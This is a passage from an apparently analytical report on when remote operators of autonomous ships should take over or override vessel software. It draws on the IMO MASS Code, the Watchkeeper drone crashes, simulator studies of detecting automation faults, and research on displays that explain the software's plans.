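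IMO gives more attention to the person taking over than to the software. The rule on ample time and information covers only crew and remote operators. The closest provisions for returning control to the software are that all necessary information can pass between the control station and the ship, and that the design documents list what must be in place before a system is activated. Such a list alone would not be enough in the harbour, because the vessel could meet every condition on it and still lack the ferry's plan. IMO also wants the master, as the captain in command is legally known, to approve any change to the voyage plan before the navigation software uses it. If marking an area as closed counts as such a change, an operator who isn't the master needs one more step, and a few more seconds, to do it.

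### Changing operators and centres

The VTS message can also get lost when one operator relieves another. The new operator can read the vessel's position and speed from the screen, but a radio conversation from five minutes ago appears there only if somebody wrote it down. A useful briefing therefore covers what the displays don't show, such as agreements with other ships, temporary restrictions, recent faults, and anything the outgoing operator was about to do.

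In Britain, *MGN 703*, a government notice on training people to operate remotely controlled uncrewed vessels, requires the master to formally hand over command to the relieving master at the end of a watch. Operators on watch must also make a formal handover. The IMO wants operators to have enough time, resources and procedures to gain situational awareness before they become responsible for a watch.

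Briefing a colleague takes longer if the operator supervises several vessels. At three minutes each, six ships take 18 minutes, and by the end the information on the first ship is 15 minutes old. An alert may also arrive during the briefing. The outgoing operator should normally deal with it because they have the more complete picture, but both operators need to know this.

A transfer between centres adds ways to lose information. The two operators can't point at the same screen, and the second centre may not receive the same radio channels. The traffic service also needs to know which centre to contact, or its next message will go to people who no longer control the vessel. Under IMO's provisions for such transfers, only one location may exercise control at a time, both the ROC and the ship should clearly indicate where that is, and there should be no loss of control during the transfer.

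IMO also expects a safe transfer to be possible when a centre fails, which may leave no time for a briefing. If a power cut takes down the first centre, its operators may be unable to speak to the second, and any notes stored only on their computers are out of reach. Operators would have to keep the log up to date during the watch and store a copy elsewhere, so that somebody taking over without warning can find out about the ferry.

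### The MASS Code

IMO (2026) announced the adoption of the MASS Code on 21 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July and is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if a crew on board does the remaining work, as well as their ROCs. Warships are exempt. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to ships below 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable, which is probably how it would come to apply to a small survey vessel.

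The main provisions on handovers are below. Part II of the Code contains general principles and Part III contains requirements for particular functions.

| Provision | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| II/8.7.4 | Crew or operators have ample time and sufficient information to gain situational awareness, assume responsibility and take control |
| II/10.7 | Software lets people understand the context, check its behaviour, take over in time to limit the risk, and get feedback on their commands |
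| II/14.2.1.13–15 | Several masters may serve on one voyage but only one at a time, and a new master has time to gain situational awareness before taking over at a ROC |
| III/16.5 | People can override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation, by simple means that are independent of that system and work immediately |
| III/18.2.5 | Control passes between locations with the necessary information and without a gap |

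The Code does not specify a length for "ample time", which is reasonable because 2.5 minutes could be plenty for a small boat but far too little for a tanker. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, therefore has to judge whether the time is sufficient when it approves the ship. It could ask the owner for a time budget based on the shortest detection range in permitted weather, the highest likely closing speed and the slowest response times from trials. The Code already calls for remote operators to take part in testing under realistic conditions before certification, and those tests could be used to measure response times.

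The provisions on override and on ample time deal with different problems. An immediate override gives the operator control, but not an understanding of the situation. An operator who uses it after two seconds may steer away from the wooden boat and into the ferry's path. An override used from shore is also not fully independent, because even if it bypasses the navigation software, the command still has to reach the ship over a data link.

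The Code defines "autonomous" as working without human intervention under specified conditions, and software can control the ship without help for as long as it can give an operator enough warning. This time condition removes much of the conflict described in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which argues from a draft of the Code that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The paper also questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

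The adopted text of the Code states that the responsible crew and operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions. Read strictly, this is hard to reconcile with Rødseth and Wennersberg's operator, who is free to do other things until an alert comes. The adopted version allows remote operators to fill the minimum crew positions, although Friedman takes the Code to require that crew to be on board.

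da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, is more concerned about what he calls a capability gap, where a person is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. A master who gets an alert 15 seconds before the last chance to turn is in that position. The Code keeps the master responsible for safe operation at all times, whether on board or ashore, but does not settle who would be legally liable for the collision.

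The next step is what IMO calls an experience-building phase. Under IMO's timetable (2026), the Maritime Safety Committee is to set up a working group in December 2026 to develop a framework for this phase. Work on a mandatory code should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society DNV, describes 2032 as the earliest date for entry into force and notes that the committee may have to revisit the schedule. IMO can adopt the code before the phase is complete.

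Da Luz proposes that, besides counting voyages without accidents, this phase should test transfers between centres, poor data links, simultaneous alerts from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He suggests that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages.

Under the Code's data storage rules, ships should keep their logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Researchers could calculate how long each step of a real handover took by using the logged times of the first detection, the alert, the operator's first command and the ship's response. They would need to collect the logs before owners delete them, and to include cases in which the operator noticed the danger but the software never sent an alert.

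## When the operator should override the vessel

The operator may think the vessel's plan is wrong even when its software hasn't requested intervention. In the harbour approach, the survey vessel turns to starboard to pass the unlit wooden boat. The operator doesn't know about the boat, so the turn looks like an unexplained move towards where the ferry is about to cross. The MASS Code's override provision covers how the operator can take control, but the operator has to decide whether to do so.

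### The four outcomes

The result depends on whether the vessel's plan is unsafe, meaning that it would end in an accident if the operator did nothing, and on what the operator does:

| | Operator overrides | Operator leaves the vessel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is unsafe | Needed override | Mistaken restraint |
| Plan is safe | Needless override | Correct restraint |

An operator who overrides the vessel more often will miss fewer necessary overrides but make more needless ones. Only better information can reduce both kinds of mistake.

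Operators also get poor feedback on their overrides. If an operator fails to override when they should, the result is an accident, which somebody will investigate. But no accident follows a successful override, whether or not it was necessary. An operator could therefore override needlessly for years and believe that each override prevented a collision.

### A simple rule

The operator should decide whether to override by comparing two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the vessel's plan is unsafe, L the loss from an accident, s the chance that an override prevents the accident, and c the loss from a needless override, such as lost time or confusion for other ships.

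If the operator leaves the vessel alone, the expected loss is pL. If the operator overrides, it is

p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)c

The first term covers overrides that come too late or don't work, and the second covers needless ones. Overriding has the lower expected loss when psL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c/(c + sL)

In this example, L is 100. Early in an encounter, the operator only has to slow the vessel down, so c might be 2 and s 0.9. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 90), or about 2%. Late in the encounter, an override means a violent manoeuvre that probably won't work. If c is 5 and s is 0.1, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 10), or 33%.

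With a threshold of 2%, the operator should slow the vessel down even when the plan is very probably safe. If 3% of plans are unsafe, 97 out of 100 overrides would be needless. Overriding is still worthwhile because the 97 needless overrides lose 2 each, or 194 in total, while the three needed ones save an average of 90 each, or 270.

An operator's doubts are also wrong more often than the operator may think. Suppose 1% of the vessel's plans are unsafe, and the operator doubts 90% of the unsafe plans and 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 plans, the operator doubts 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 15% of the doubts are correct. That is far above the early threshold and far below the late one, so the operator should act on a doubt early in the encounter but look for confirmation first if it is late.

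### What the rule leaves out

These numbers are invented, and the rule omits several things that matter at sea. The most serious is that an override can itself cause an accident. If a needless override has a probability h of doing so, its expected loss rises from c to c + hL. With h = 0.05 early in the encounter, the threshold rises from 2% to 7%, and with h = 0.2 late in the encounter, it rises from 33% to 71%. A late override therefore needs strong evidence, even though time pressure makes the operator feel the need to act.

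The rule also treats "override" as a single action, but in the harbour the operator could either cancel the turn or slow the vessel down. Cancelling the turn would put the vessel back on course to hit the boat. Slowing down deals with both the boat and the ferry, so the operator can do it before finding out which picture is right. When an action is safe in both pictures, it is usually the best first choice.

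A third option is to check before deciding. Suppose p is 10% and the early values of c and s apply. Overriding immediately has an expected loss of 2.8. If the operator first makes a check that establishes whether the plan is safe, a loss occurs only when the plan is unsafe and the later override fails. Checking is better as long as s stays above 0.72. If s falls to 0.8, the expected loss is 2.0, but if it falls to 0.6, the loss is 4.0 and overriding immediately would have been better. Few checks are conclusive, so the real benefit would be smaller. Slowing the vessel first would help keep s high during the check.

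Finally, c should include the operator's attention. If taking over one vessel leaves five others unwatched, c might be 10 instead of 2, which raises the early threshold from 2% to 10%. The same doubt could then justify an override when an operator supervises one vessel but not when they supervise six.

### Whom to believe

The rule works only as well as the operator estimates p. When the operator's picture and the vessel's disagree, that estimate should depend on which of them has the better source for the disputed fact, how recent that source is, and whether any supporting source is independent.

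Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change the operator's estimate. Suppose the operator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the ferry will turn, or odds of 1 to 4, and the traffic service then reports that it will. If the service gives such a report for 95% of ferries that turn and 5% of those that don't, the report is 19 times as likely when the ferry is going to turn. The odds become 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%.

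A colleague's report of the same message adds no evidence, because the colleague would repeat the message whether it was right or wrong. A separate call from the ferry's bridge, if equally reliable and independent, raises the probability to 99%. The message's age can lower the probability. If there is a one in four chance that the ferry's master has changed plans since the original message, the probability drops from 83% to 67%, because the message is worthless if the plans have changed.

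By the same reasoning, the operator shouldn't dismiss the wooden boat just because it is missing from the AIS chart. A boat without a transmitter never appears on that chart, so its absence isn't evidence either way. If the camera detects 90% of such boats and gives a false detection in 5% of cases where there is no boat, a detection raises the chance that a boat is there from 5% to almost 50%. An unexplained turn may also mean that the software has detected something the operator's screen doesn't show.

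The vessel's sensors are nearby, fast and precise, which is a reason to defer to it. Its radar may update every few seconds while the operator looks at an AIS position half a minute old, and the vessel can calculate a CPA much more accurately than a person can judge one from video. Its software can also respond without waiting for a data link. However, precision doesn't protect against a faulty source, since a spoofed satellite position looks as precise as a real one.

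The argument for deferring to the operator is that many dangers depend on context and intentions, which the sensors can't measure. An operator can also question the automation. Software that gets its heading from a single faulty compass has no other heading to compare it with, but a person may notice that the coastline is in the wrong place. But the operator's knowledge of the context may be out of date, and an operator busy with other vessels may have only just looked at the screen.

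Neither argument justifies always trusting one side. It is more useful to ask who has the better source for each fact:

| Disputed fact | Usually the better source | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is nearby | The vessel's radar and cameras | The software misses an object that a person can see on the video |
| How another ship is moving now | The vessel's radar | The tracker hasn't caught up with a turn |
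| What another ship will do next | The operator, through VTS or radio | The other crew changes its plan |
| Whether a channel is open | The operator, through official notices | The notice is out of date |
| Where the vessel is | Radar compared with the charted coast | There is no coast within range |
| What the vessel is doing now | Its mode and motion data | The sensor behind the data is faulty |

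### The Watchkeeper crash

A crew with a partly correct understanding of the situation can override a safe plan, as happened before the British Army's Watchkeeper drone WK050 crashed near Aberporth in Wales on 13 June 2018. The Defence Safety Authority investigated the crash. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the inquiry's report after a freedom of information request but withheld some details, partly to protect a contractor's commercial interests.

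In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues used the report to reconstruct the crew's decisions with the help of four experts on uncrewed systems. They applied the perceptual cycle model, in which people's expectations guide what they look at and do, and what they then see changes or strengthens those expectations.

Five people were in the ground control station, including two pilots and an instructor. The first pilot decided to land early because of gusts across the runway, and told the second pilot that there would be no intentional manual aborts. The drone landed automatically, reporting each stage on a display. If its software didn't detect contact with the ground within a set window, the drone would abort the landing and climb to try again.

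The drone touched down, but the software did not register the landing. Air traffic control told the crew that the drone had landed further along the runway than planned. The drone then drifted right onto the grass. The crew could see the grass on the video, although the camera was facing backwards, its normal position for landing. The second pilot at first called out that the drone was left of the centreline.

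| Time after the automatic abort | The drone | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The software aborts the landing and displays an alert | Nobody notices the alert |
| 4 seconds | It is already carrying out the abort | The first pilot commands an abort and sees no response |
| 6 seconds | It is about 12 m above the ground | The first pilot cuts the engine |

Lynch and colleagues also give the delay before the manual abort as two seconds at one point, but four seconds fits their six-second timeline.

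The crew believed the drone was still on the grass. The ground in the video looked stationary, and they knew from earlier trials that the drone lost speed quickly on grass, so they thought they had to cut the engine at once. The drone glided across a road and hit a tree. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* puts the tree 900 m beyond the intended landing point. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* adds that pupils were having a sports day at a school less than a mile away.

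The inquiry named the engine cut as the cause of the accident, the crew's loss of situational awareness as a causal factor, and the display as a contributing factor. It found that if the crew had left the drone alone, it would have completed its climb and they could have ordered another approach. Forces News quotes this finding as "had the crew taken control", which makes sense only if a "not" is missing.

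The pilots should have been watching the landing display. After a normal touchdown, it would have shown "ground contact" and then "free roll". Instead, it showed the abort alert, and the altitude and climb rate indicated that the drone was flying. Lynch and colleagues point out that the alert was hard to see, so blaming the pilots for missing it is not enough.

The crew was right that the drone had touched down, but their information was several seconds old, and the software's plan was safe even though the software was wrong about the landing. An operator who finds an error in the vessel's situational awareness therefore needs to check whether it makes the vessel's plan unsafe before overriding it.

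The manual abort was harmless because the drone was already aborting, but cutting the engine is reasonable only on the ground and disastrous in the air. Suppose a drone rolling across grass risks a loss of 20, cutting the engine averts that loss with a probability of 0.9, and cutting it in flight causes a loss of 100. The crew should then cut the engine only if they are at least 85% sure that the drone is on the ground. They may well have been surer than that, so following this rule would not have saved the drone, but checking the altitude would have.

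An earlier Watchkeeper accident, in 2014, had the opposite cause. FlightGlobal reports that the software registered ground contact while the drone was still in the air and pitched it forward, as it would after a landing, so the drone dived into the ground. The system indicated that the drone had landed, and the crew learned of the accident only from a call on the airport's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, without effect. The crew should have trusted the software's plan in 2018, but the software's actions destroyed the drone in 2014. In both cases the question was whether the drone was on the ground, and a reliable measurement of its height would have been a better guide than a general policy of trusting either the crew or the software.

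These accidents happened within seconds, while a ship's operator often has minutes. The risk of looking at the wrong screen may still apply to ships. Lynch and colleagues cite Osga and McWilliams, who studied an interface for uncrewed ships and found a high risk that distracted operators would mistake the system's mode. The rear camera view could also distract them from other visual tasks.

### Recognising faults in the automation

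Operators can also fail to override when they should. Chan (2024), in *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, tested how well 50 navigators and cadets noticed faults on a simulated bridge. The participants supervised an autopilot while doing routine paperwork, which is similar to the job of an operator in a remote operations centre.

Each participant completed three 20-minute exercises. In one, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard and the ship began to turn. In another, the gyrocompass, which supplies the autopilot's heading, began to drift 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot followed the false heading, so the ship left its course while the heading display and radar still showed it on course. Participants could find the error by watching the positions of other ships or switching to the second gyrocompass. The third exercise had repeated fire alarms but no navigation fault.

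If nobody reacted to a fault, an alarm eventually sounded to show that the ship was too far off its track. Chan then ran a second experiment with 60 participants, using only a gyro fault. The ship drifted more slowly, at 1 degree a minute, and the exercise lasted 30 minutes. The results were very similar:

| | Rudder fault, first study | Gyro fault, first study | Gyro fault, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
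| Participants | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 (52%) | 8 (16%) | 9 (15%) |
| Reacted after the alarm | 19 (38%) | 7 (14%) | 9 (15%) |
| Did not react | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) | 42 (70%) |

The alarm made a large difference only for the rudder fault. Of the 24 people who had not reacted to that fault before the alarm, 19 (79%) did so afterward. For the gyro fault, 7 of 42 reacted after the alarm in the first study and 9 of 51 in the second, about one in six each time. One likely reason is that the radar confirmed the ship was turning during the rudder fault, while the heading display contradicted the alarm during the gyro fault. Most participants seem to have trusted the display or ignored the alarm.

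Alarm fatigue may also have contributed. In the second study, routine alarms sounded every five minutes. Mariners whom Chan interviewed said that a ship's bridge is rarely silent and that many alarms need little or no action.

Chan attributes the missed gyro faults to complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The comparison with the rudder fault doesn't prove this, because the gyro fault was also harder to see. A participant who regularly checked the main heading display would still have seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that navigators often miss this kind of fault, but not how much of the problem comes from trust and how much from misleading instruments.

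Experience helped only somewhat. Half of the qualified second and third officers missed the gyro fault in the first study. Many of those who noticed it steered the ship back by hand and then returned control to the autopilot. Unless they had also switched to the second gyrocompass, the autopilot would have followed the false heading again. An override that corrects a vessel's course but not the cause of the error may need repeating a few minutes later.

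*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes the second study, which also tested whether a short video could help. Half of the participants watched a five-minute video on situational awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept what automation indicates). The other half watched one of the same length on autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Each group had 15 qualified officers and 15 cadets with at least a year at sea.

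Fifteen of the 30 participants who watched the behavioural video recognised the fault, compared with 3 of the 30 who watched the technical one. This is a large difference for such a short video. However, participants went straight from the video to the simulator, so the behavioural video may have worked as a warning that something was about to fail. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for a week, or even for a four-hour watch. Every participant saw one of the videos, so the experiment also can't show how much better the behavioural video was than no training.

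Participants found it easier to recognise the fault than to deal with it. Eighteen called the captain, eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, and only three also asked for a test of the steering gear. The researchers required that request for a correct diagnosis, which is a strict standard, since the eight who switched had already removed the cause of the drift.

Participants' answers to general questions about the exercise did not predict who would notice the fault. Those who missed it scored slightly higher on situational awareness than those who noticed it, though the difference was not statistically significant. A supervisor can know the ship's speed, the nearby traffic and the intended course without noticing that the automation is no longer following that course.

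### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Operators who trust automation more than its performance justifies (over-reliance) tend to leave it alone when they should override it, while those who trust it less than its performance justifies (under-reliance) tend to override it needlessly. But a single mistake doesn't show that an operator has either problem. The WK050 crew needlessly overrode the landing software, yet they don't appear to have distrusted it in general. They had let it land the drone, and overrode it because they misjudged what it was doing.

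Chan's experiments are good evidence that supervisors miss some automation failures, but they can't measure both kinds of reliance. The gyrocompass failed in every run of the gyro exercises, so anyone who took control from the autopilot in time was right to do so. Two groups could each catch 15 of 30 faults but behave differently in 30 further runs without a fault, with the first taking control once and the second 12 times. Chan's measure would give both groups the same score, although the second is much more suspicious of a working autopilot. The behavioural video may have improved participants' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

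People's stated views on automation are also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the questionnaire for the first study, participants tended to agree that automation can't replace seafarers, but most still let the faulty autopilot take the ship off course. In the second study, those who recognised the fault expressed less trust in automated systems they had trained with. They also said they would be more likely to trust the automation when tired, but the researchers suspect the wording of the questions caused confusion.

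The simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues is closer to remote supervision. Participants did worse with three vessels than with one. Each participant first took control when the automation issued a takeover request, then had to detect a second critical event and take over without a request. Because the unrequested takeover always came second, participants had already seen one thing go wrong and were probably more alert than an operator on a quiet watch.

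A centre can use these results to decide in advance what its operators should do when they doubt a vessel's actions. For example, it could let them slow any vessel without asking permission, because slowing early carries little risk. Cancelling a turn is riskier, so it could require them to check an independent source first if there is time. These rules would also help in cases like the harbour approach, where the operator has a good reason to worry about the ferry but doesn't yet know why the vessel is turning.

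After each override, the centre could run the vessel's original plan in a simulator with the recorded traffic to estimate whether the override was necessary. This would give operators the feedback they don't get at sea. It would work best when the other ships kept their course and speed, because once they respond to the override, the recording no longer shows what they would have done without it.

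## Getting information from each picture into the other

In the harbour approach, the operator needs to know about the wooden boat, and the vessel's software needs to know about the ferry's turn. Conveying each fact takes a different kind of design. A person can make sense of almost anything on a screen but may not look at it in time. Software processes an entry at once, but the entry changes the vessel's plan only if the planner has a way to represent that information.

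### What the vessel can show

Transparency is how far the automation shows what it has detected, what it intends and how sure it is. To work out what a supervisor needs to see, van de Merwe (2023) divides collision avoidance into four stages: detecting conditions, analysing them, planning an action and controlling it. In the harbour, a display that covered all four might look like this:

| Stage | What the display shows | In the harbour approach |
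|---|---|---|
| Detection | Each object, the sensors behind it and its latest measurement | Small object ahead, camera only, two seconds old |
| Analysis | Which objects count as hazards | On the vessel's course, CPA close to zero |
| Planning | Intended path and the reason for it | Turn to starboard to pass the object |
| Control | Current mode and progress of the manoeuvre | Automatic, turn under way |

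An operator who saw only the planned path would still not know the reason for a turn. One who saw only the detections would know about the boat but not whether the software was going to avoid it.

Two identical symbols on a chart can be based on very different evidence. If radar, camera and AIS all support a track, the object is almost certainly there. If only AIS does, the position may be a false broadcast, and if only the camera does, the object may be glare. A small letter beside the symbol for each supporting sensor would be enough to distinguish these cases.

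Confidence is harder to show. If the label on the wooden boat is "boat, 70%", the figure could be the probability that anything is there, or the probability that the object is a boat and not a buoy. The first matters more here, because the vessel should avoid a buoy too. In an experiment on people working with a software agent, access to the agent's reasoning seemed to encourage complacency when the added information was ambiguous. Operators decided faster and performed worse.

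### Experiments with more and less information

A planned route is the least a vessel can usefully show. In a Norwegian ship simulator, seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80 m container ship in eight encounters based on real traffic around a ferry crossing. When a conflict was coming up, a chart showed the original route and a proposed detour, and the officer had one to two minutes to decide whether to take over. Experts had independently judged which proposals needed intervention.

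The officers did well in simple encounters and much worse in complex ones. All seven correctly took over in one encounter, but five took over needlessly in another, and two of those five then came too close to another ship without noticing. One officer took over in seven of the eight encounters, another in only two. How well the officers said they understood the system's reasoning had no clear relation to how often they made the right decision.

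In several of the needless interventions, the officer agreed with the proposed manoeuvre and took control only to start it sooner. A button that starts the vessel's plan immediately would have satisfied these officers without a change of control. But all seven officers saw the same display, so the experiment can't show whether more information would have helped with the other needless interventions.

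Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, did vary the display, adding layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. They measured the SA of nautical students and licensed navigators with Endsley's freeze technique. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection. Similarly, nineteen Swedish navigators who tried collision-avoidance software from the Finnish company Wärtsilä regarded it as an adviser that showed how an encounter might unfold. But the layers Madsen and colleagues tested did not improve SA at every level, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. If that tendency is real, a display can give supervisors a better idea of what the vessel will do while making them less inclined to stop it.

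The largest of these ship experiments, reported in van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), was a controlled experiment with 34 navigators. Van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then designed displays with five more. The experiment found effects on SA and task performance but none on mental workload. The University of South-Eastern Norway's summary of the thesis, *Public defense* (2024), describes better understanding and awareness among operators. The workload result is encouraging because adding items to a screen gives operators more to read, but 34 people may be too few to reveal a small increase.

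Evidence from other fields is mostly consistent with this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of them military and none from shipping. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of machine and how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display.

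An experiment outside shipping shows why transparency may not help an operator who has little time. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a simulated base with a team of unmanned vehicles and an advisory agent. With more transparency, they performed better and relied on the agent more appropriately, but they took longer to respond. A few extra seconds would matter far more to a ship's operator who has 15 seconds to respond than to one who has seven minutes.

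The other case comes from nuclear plant control, where *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments. The first two found benefits from transparency in automation that ran individual components. The third found no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. An autonomous vessel is more like the automation in the third experiment, so a designer can't assume that the benefit carries over. The separate displays may also partly explain the lack of benefit, which would fit the variation in the 2022 review.

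### Giving a reason for a manoeuvre

A route and a list of hazards don't explain why the software rejected other manoeuvres. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that does. Their planner picks the simulated manoeuvre with the lowest total of several costs, such as collision risk. The display compares that manoeuvre with an alternative and shows one reason, the cost with the largest value of

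cost of the alternative − cost of the chosen manoeuvre

Invented costs for the harbour approach, which leave out the ferry's turn, show how this works.

| Cost | Turn to starboard | Keep course | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 80 | 8 |
| Change from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Change from planned course | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from the last command | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 80 | 32 |

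The software turns to starboard. Turning differs from keeping course most in collision risk (75), so the display would show how far from the boat the vessel would pass on each path. The operator learns from this that there is a boat. Turning differs from slowing down most in speed (20). An operator worried about the ferry can see that the software rejected slowing down mainly to keep to its planned speed, and need not hesitate much before ordering the vessel to slow down.

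The display can give a reason for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. The chosen manoeuvre has the lowest total cost, so unless there is a tie, it scores lower than each alternative on at least one cost. The display also never mentions anything the planner leaves out. The explanation for the starboard turn is correct about the boat, but the turn would still take the vessel into the ferry's path.

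Jose and colleagues showed the display to four mariners who hold or have held senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of a simulated 8 m boat and decided whether to accept its proposed manoeuvre or take over. They could pause and rewind, so the study did not test decisions under realistic time pressure. They rated the explanations useful for understanding the planner, but were less sure that the information was enough for a decision. The ratings also suggested extra workload. In the first and simplest encounter, one participant looked only at the planned path. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships are involved.

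In the third video, with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined the plan. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different manoeuvre, which would have broken a collision rule. A better explanation would probably not have changed their minds, because the planner had no way to contact anyone.

The study had no comparison group without explanations, and Jose and colleagues warn that the display's novelty may have raised its ratings. Designers can take ideas from the study, but it does not show that explanations lead to better decisions.

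### Where and when to show it

Information also has to be where the operator is looking. In the five-person trial in *Foundation models on the bridge*, one screen showed the alert and a written description of the hazard, and a second screen below it showed the map. All five participants took over and manoeuvred safely, and all preferred the alerts to no guidance. But the layout split their attention, and they asked for the vessel's course and predicted path to be shown on the camera image. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how much time an overlay would save.

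An alert about the wooden boat could be one line of text on the video: "Unlit boat ahead, camera only. Turning to starboard in 20 seconds." This gives the operator the hazard, the sensor that detected it, the vessel's plan and the time left to object. A sound would help an operator who is looking at another vessel, and the text should stay on the screen for anyone who missed the sound.

Mariners in the study by Jose and colleagues disagreed about when explanations should appear, and the researchers suggest giving them on request. This suits an operator who has noticed something odd, but before the turn begins, an operator who doesn't know about the wooden boat has no reason to ask about it. The vessel should therefore announce the boat and the planned turn unprompted, and provide the comparison with other manoeuvres on request.

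Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships, propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state, for instance from brain activity, and adjusts how much it explains. Reducing detail may help an overloaded operator, but a chart with few symbols could then mean either that the water is quiet or that the display has hidden objects because the operator is busy. A display that hides objects should at least show how many it has hidden.

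The operator also needs a quick way to act on what the display shows. Madsen and Kim (2024) argue in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* that alternative decisions should be easy to execute. In the harbour, the display could have a button for slowing down next to the planned turn.

### From the operator to the vessel

An operator can draw a circle on a chart or type a note that the next person on watch will understand, but the planner may not use either. As tested, the planner used by Jose and colleagues has costs for moving vessels, the collision rules, and changes of course and speed, but none for fixed hazards. If an operator marked a closed area on its chart, the planned route would not change.

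Each type of entry needs its own representation in the software:

| Entry | What the planner must represent | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uncharted hazard | An object that no sensor has detected, with an uncertain position | The software deletes it because the sensors don't confirm it |
| No-go area | A boundary, start and end times, and whether the vessel may ever cross it | The closure leaves no path at all |
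| Another ship's intention | A future path attached to that ship's track, with a probability | The software treats the path as certain |
| Tighter limit | A CPA or speed limit that the operator can change | The limit affects encounters that were fine before |

The reported position of an uncharted hazard is out of date as soon as the object drifts. Suppose the traffic service passes on a ten-minute-old report of a floating container, accurate to 50 m. If the container drifts at up to 1 knot, it can have moved about 310 m, so the planner has to avoid a circle of radius 360 m. The radius grows by another 31 m every minute, and the circle soon blocks a channel 500 m wide. A good detection by the vessel's own sensors would shrink the circle again, provided the software matches the new track to the operator's entry. A clear radar screen is only weak evidence that the container isn't there, because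 radar can miss an object so low in the water.

The ferry needs a different treatment, because the operator's information concerns the future. To use the message from the traffic service, the planner has to hold two forecasts, the tracker's straight line and the turn, and weigh them. If p is the probability that the ferry turns, the collision risk of a manoeuvre is

(1 − p) × risk if the ferry holds its course + p × risk if it turns

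In the invented example, suppose the starboard turn has a collision risk of 5 if the ferry holds its course and 75 if it turns. Other penalties add 13, so the total is 18 + 70p, where p is the probability that the ferry turns. Slowing down has a penalty of 32 either way. The software should therefore slow down if p exceeds 20%, and given the traffic service's message, p is about 83%. The message can change the plan even if the operator isn't certain about the ferry and doesn't enter an exact probability.

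Some planners keep only one forecast per ship, so an operator who expects the ferry to turn can only replace the straight-line forecast with a turning one. Software that treats the turn as certain might then steer to port to pass behind the ferry, which would put the vessel in its path if the ferry's master changed plans and held course. A planner that keeps both forecasts can account for that risk.

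Changing a limit is the easiest kind of entry to build, but also the least precise. An operator might try to protect the vessel from the ferry by doubling the minimum passing distance. But the software still predicts that the ferry will pass to port, so the larger distance pushes the vessel further to starboard, towards the pier where the ferry is going. A lower speed limit would work much better.

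The operator also needs confirmation that the entry has reached the planner. The vessel should send back both the entry and the resulting path. If the path hasn't changed, either the planner used the entry and kept the same path or the software didn't use the entry, and the display should show which. Simple checks can catch typing errors, such as a hazard entered as ten miles from the vessel when the operator meant one mile.

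Software could save the operator typing time by turning the traffic service's spoken message into a draft entry to approve. Design students in Norway built a conversational interface for an autonomous ship on GPT-3, a language model several generations old, and tested it with nine ship officers and VTS operators. The participants felt they could learn the ship's status and intentions by talking to it. These are impressions of getting information from the ship, and they don't show that such a model would enter a hazard in the right place.

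Zhang and colleagues favour a standard way for ships to exchange routes and intentions as data. The survey vessel could then receive the ferry's planned turn without an operator relaying it. This wouldn't help with the wooden boat, which has no transmitter.

### Teamwork that an observer can see

Lynch's thesis uses behavioural markers, observable actions that contribute to good or poor performance, to check whether people and automation exchange information well. Trainers already use lists of these markers for ship's officers, pilots and surgeons. Lynch combined several of the lists and asked which behaviours also make sense from person to machine and from machine to person. Two specialists in training operators of autonomous ships then reviewed the result.

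The list covers nine areas: communication, decision-making, leadership, monitoring each other's performance, backing each other up, adaptability, SA, shared mental models and trust. Creating a good team atmosphere dropped out because a machine can't do it. Some examples are:

| Direction | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to vessel | Adds an uncharted hazard in time for the software to replan | Adds it too late or not at all |
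| Operator to vessel | Checks a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it | Accepts or rejects it without thinking |
| Vessel to operator | Shares relevant information unprompted and in a combined form | Shares it late or in pieces |
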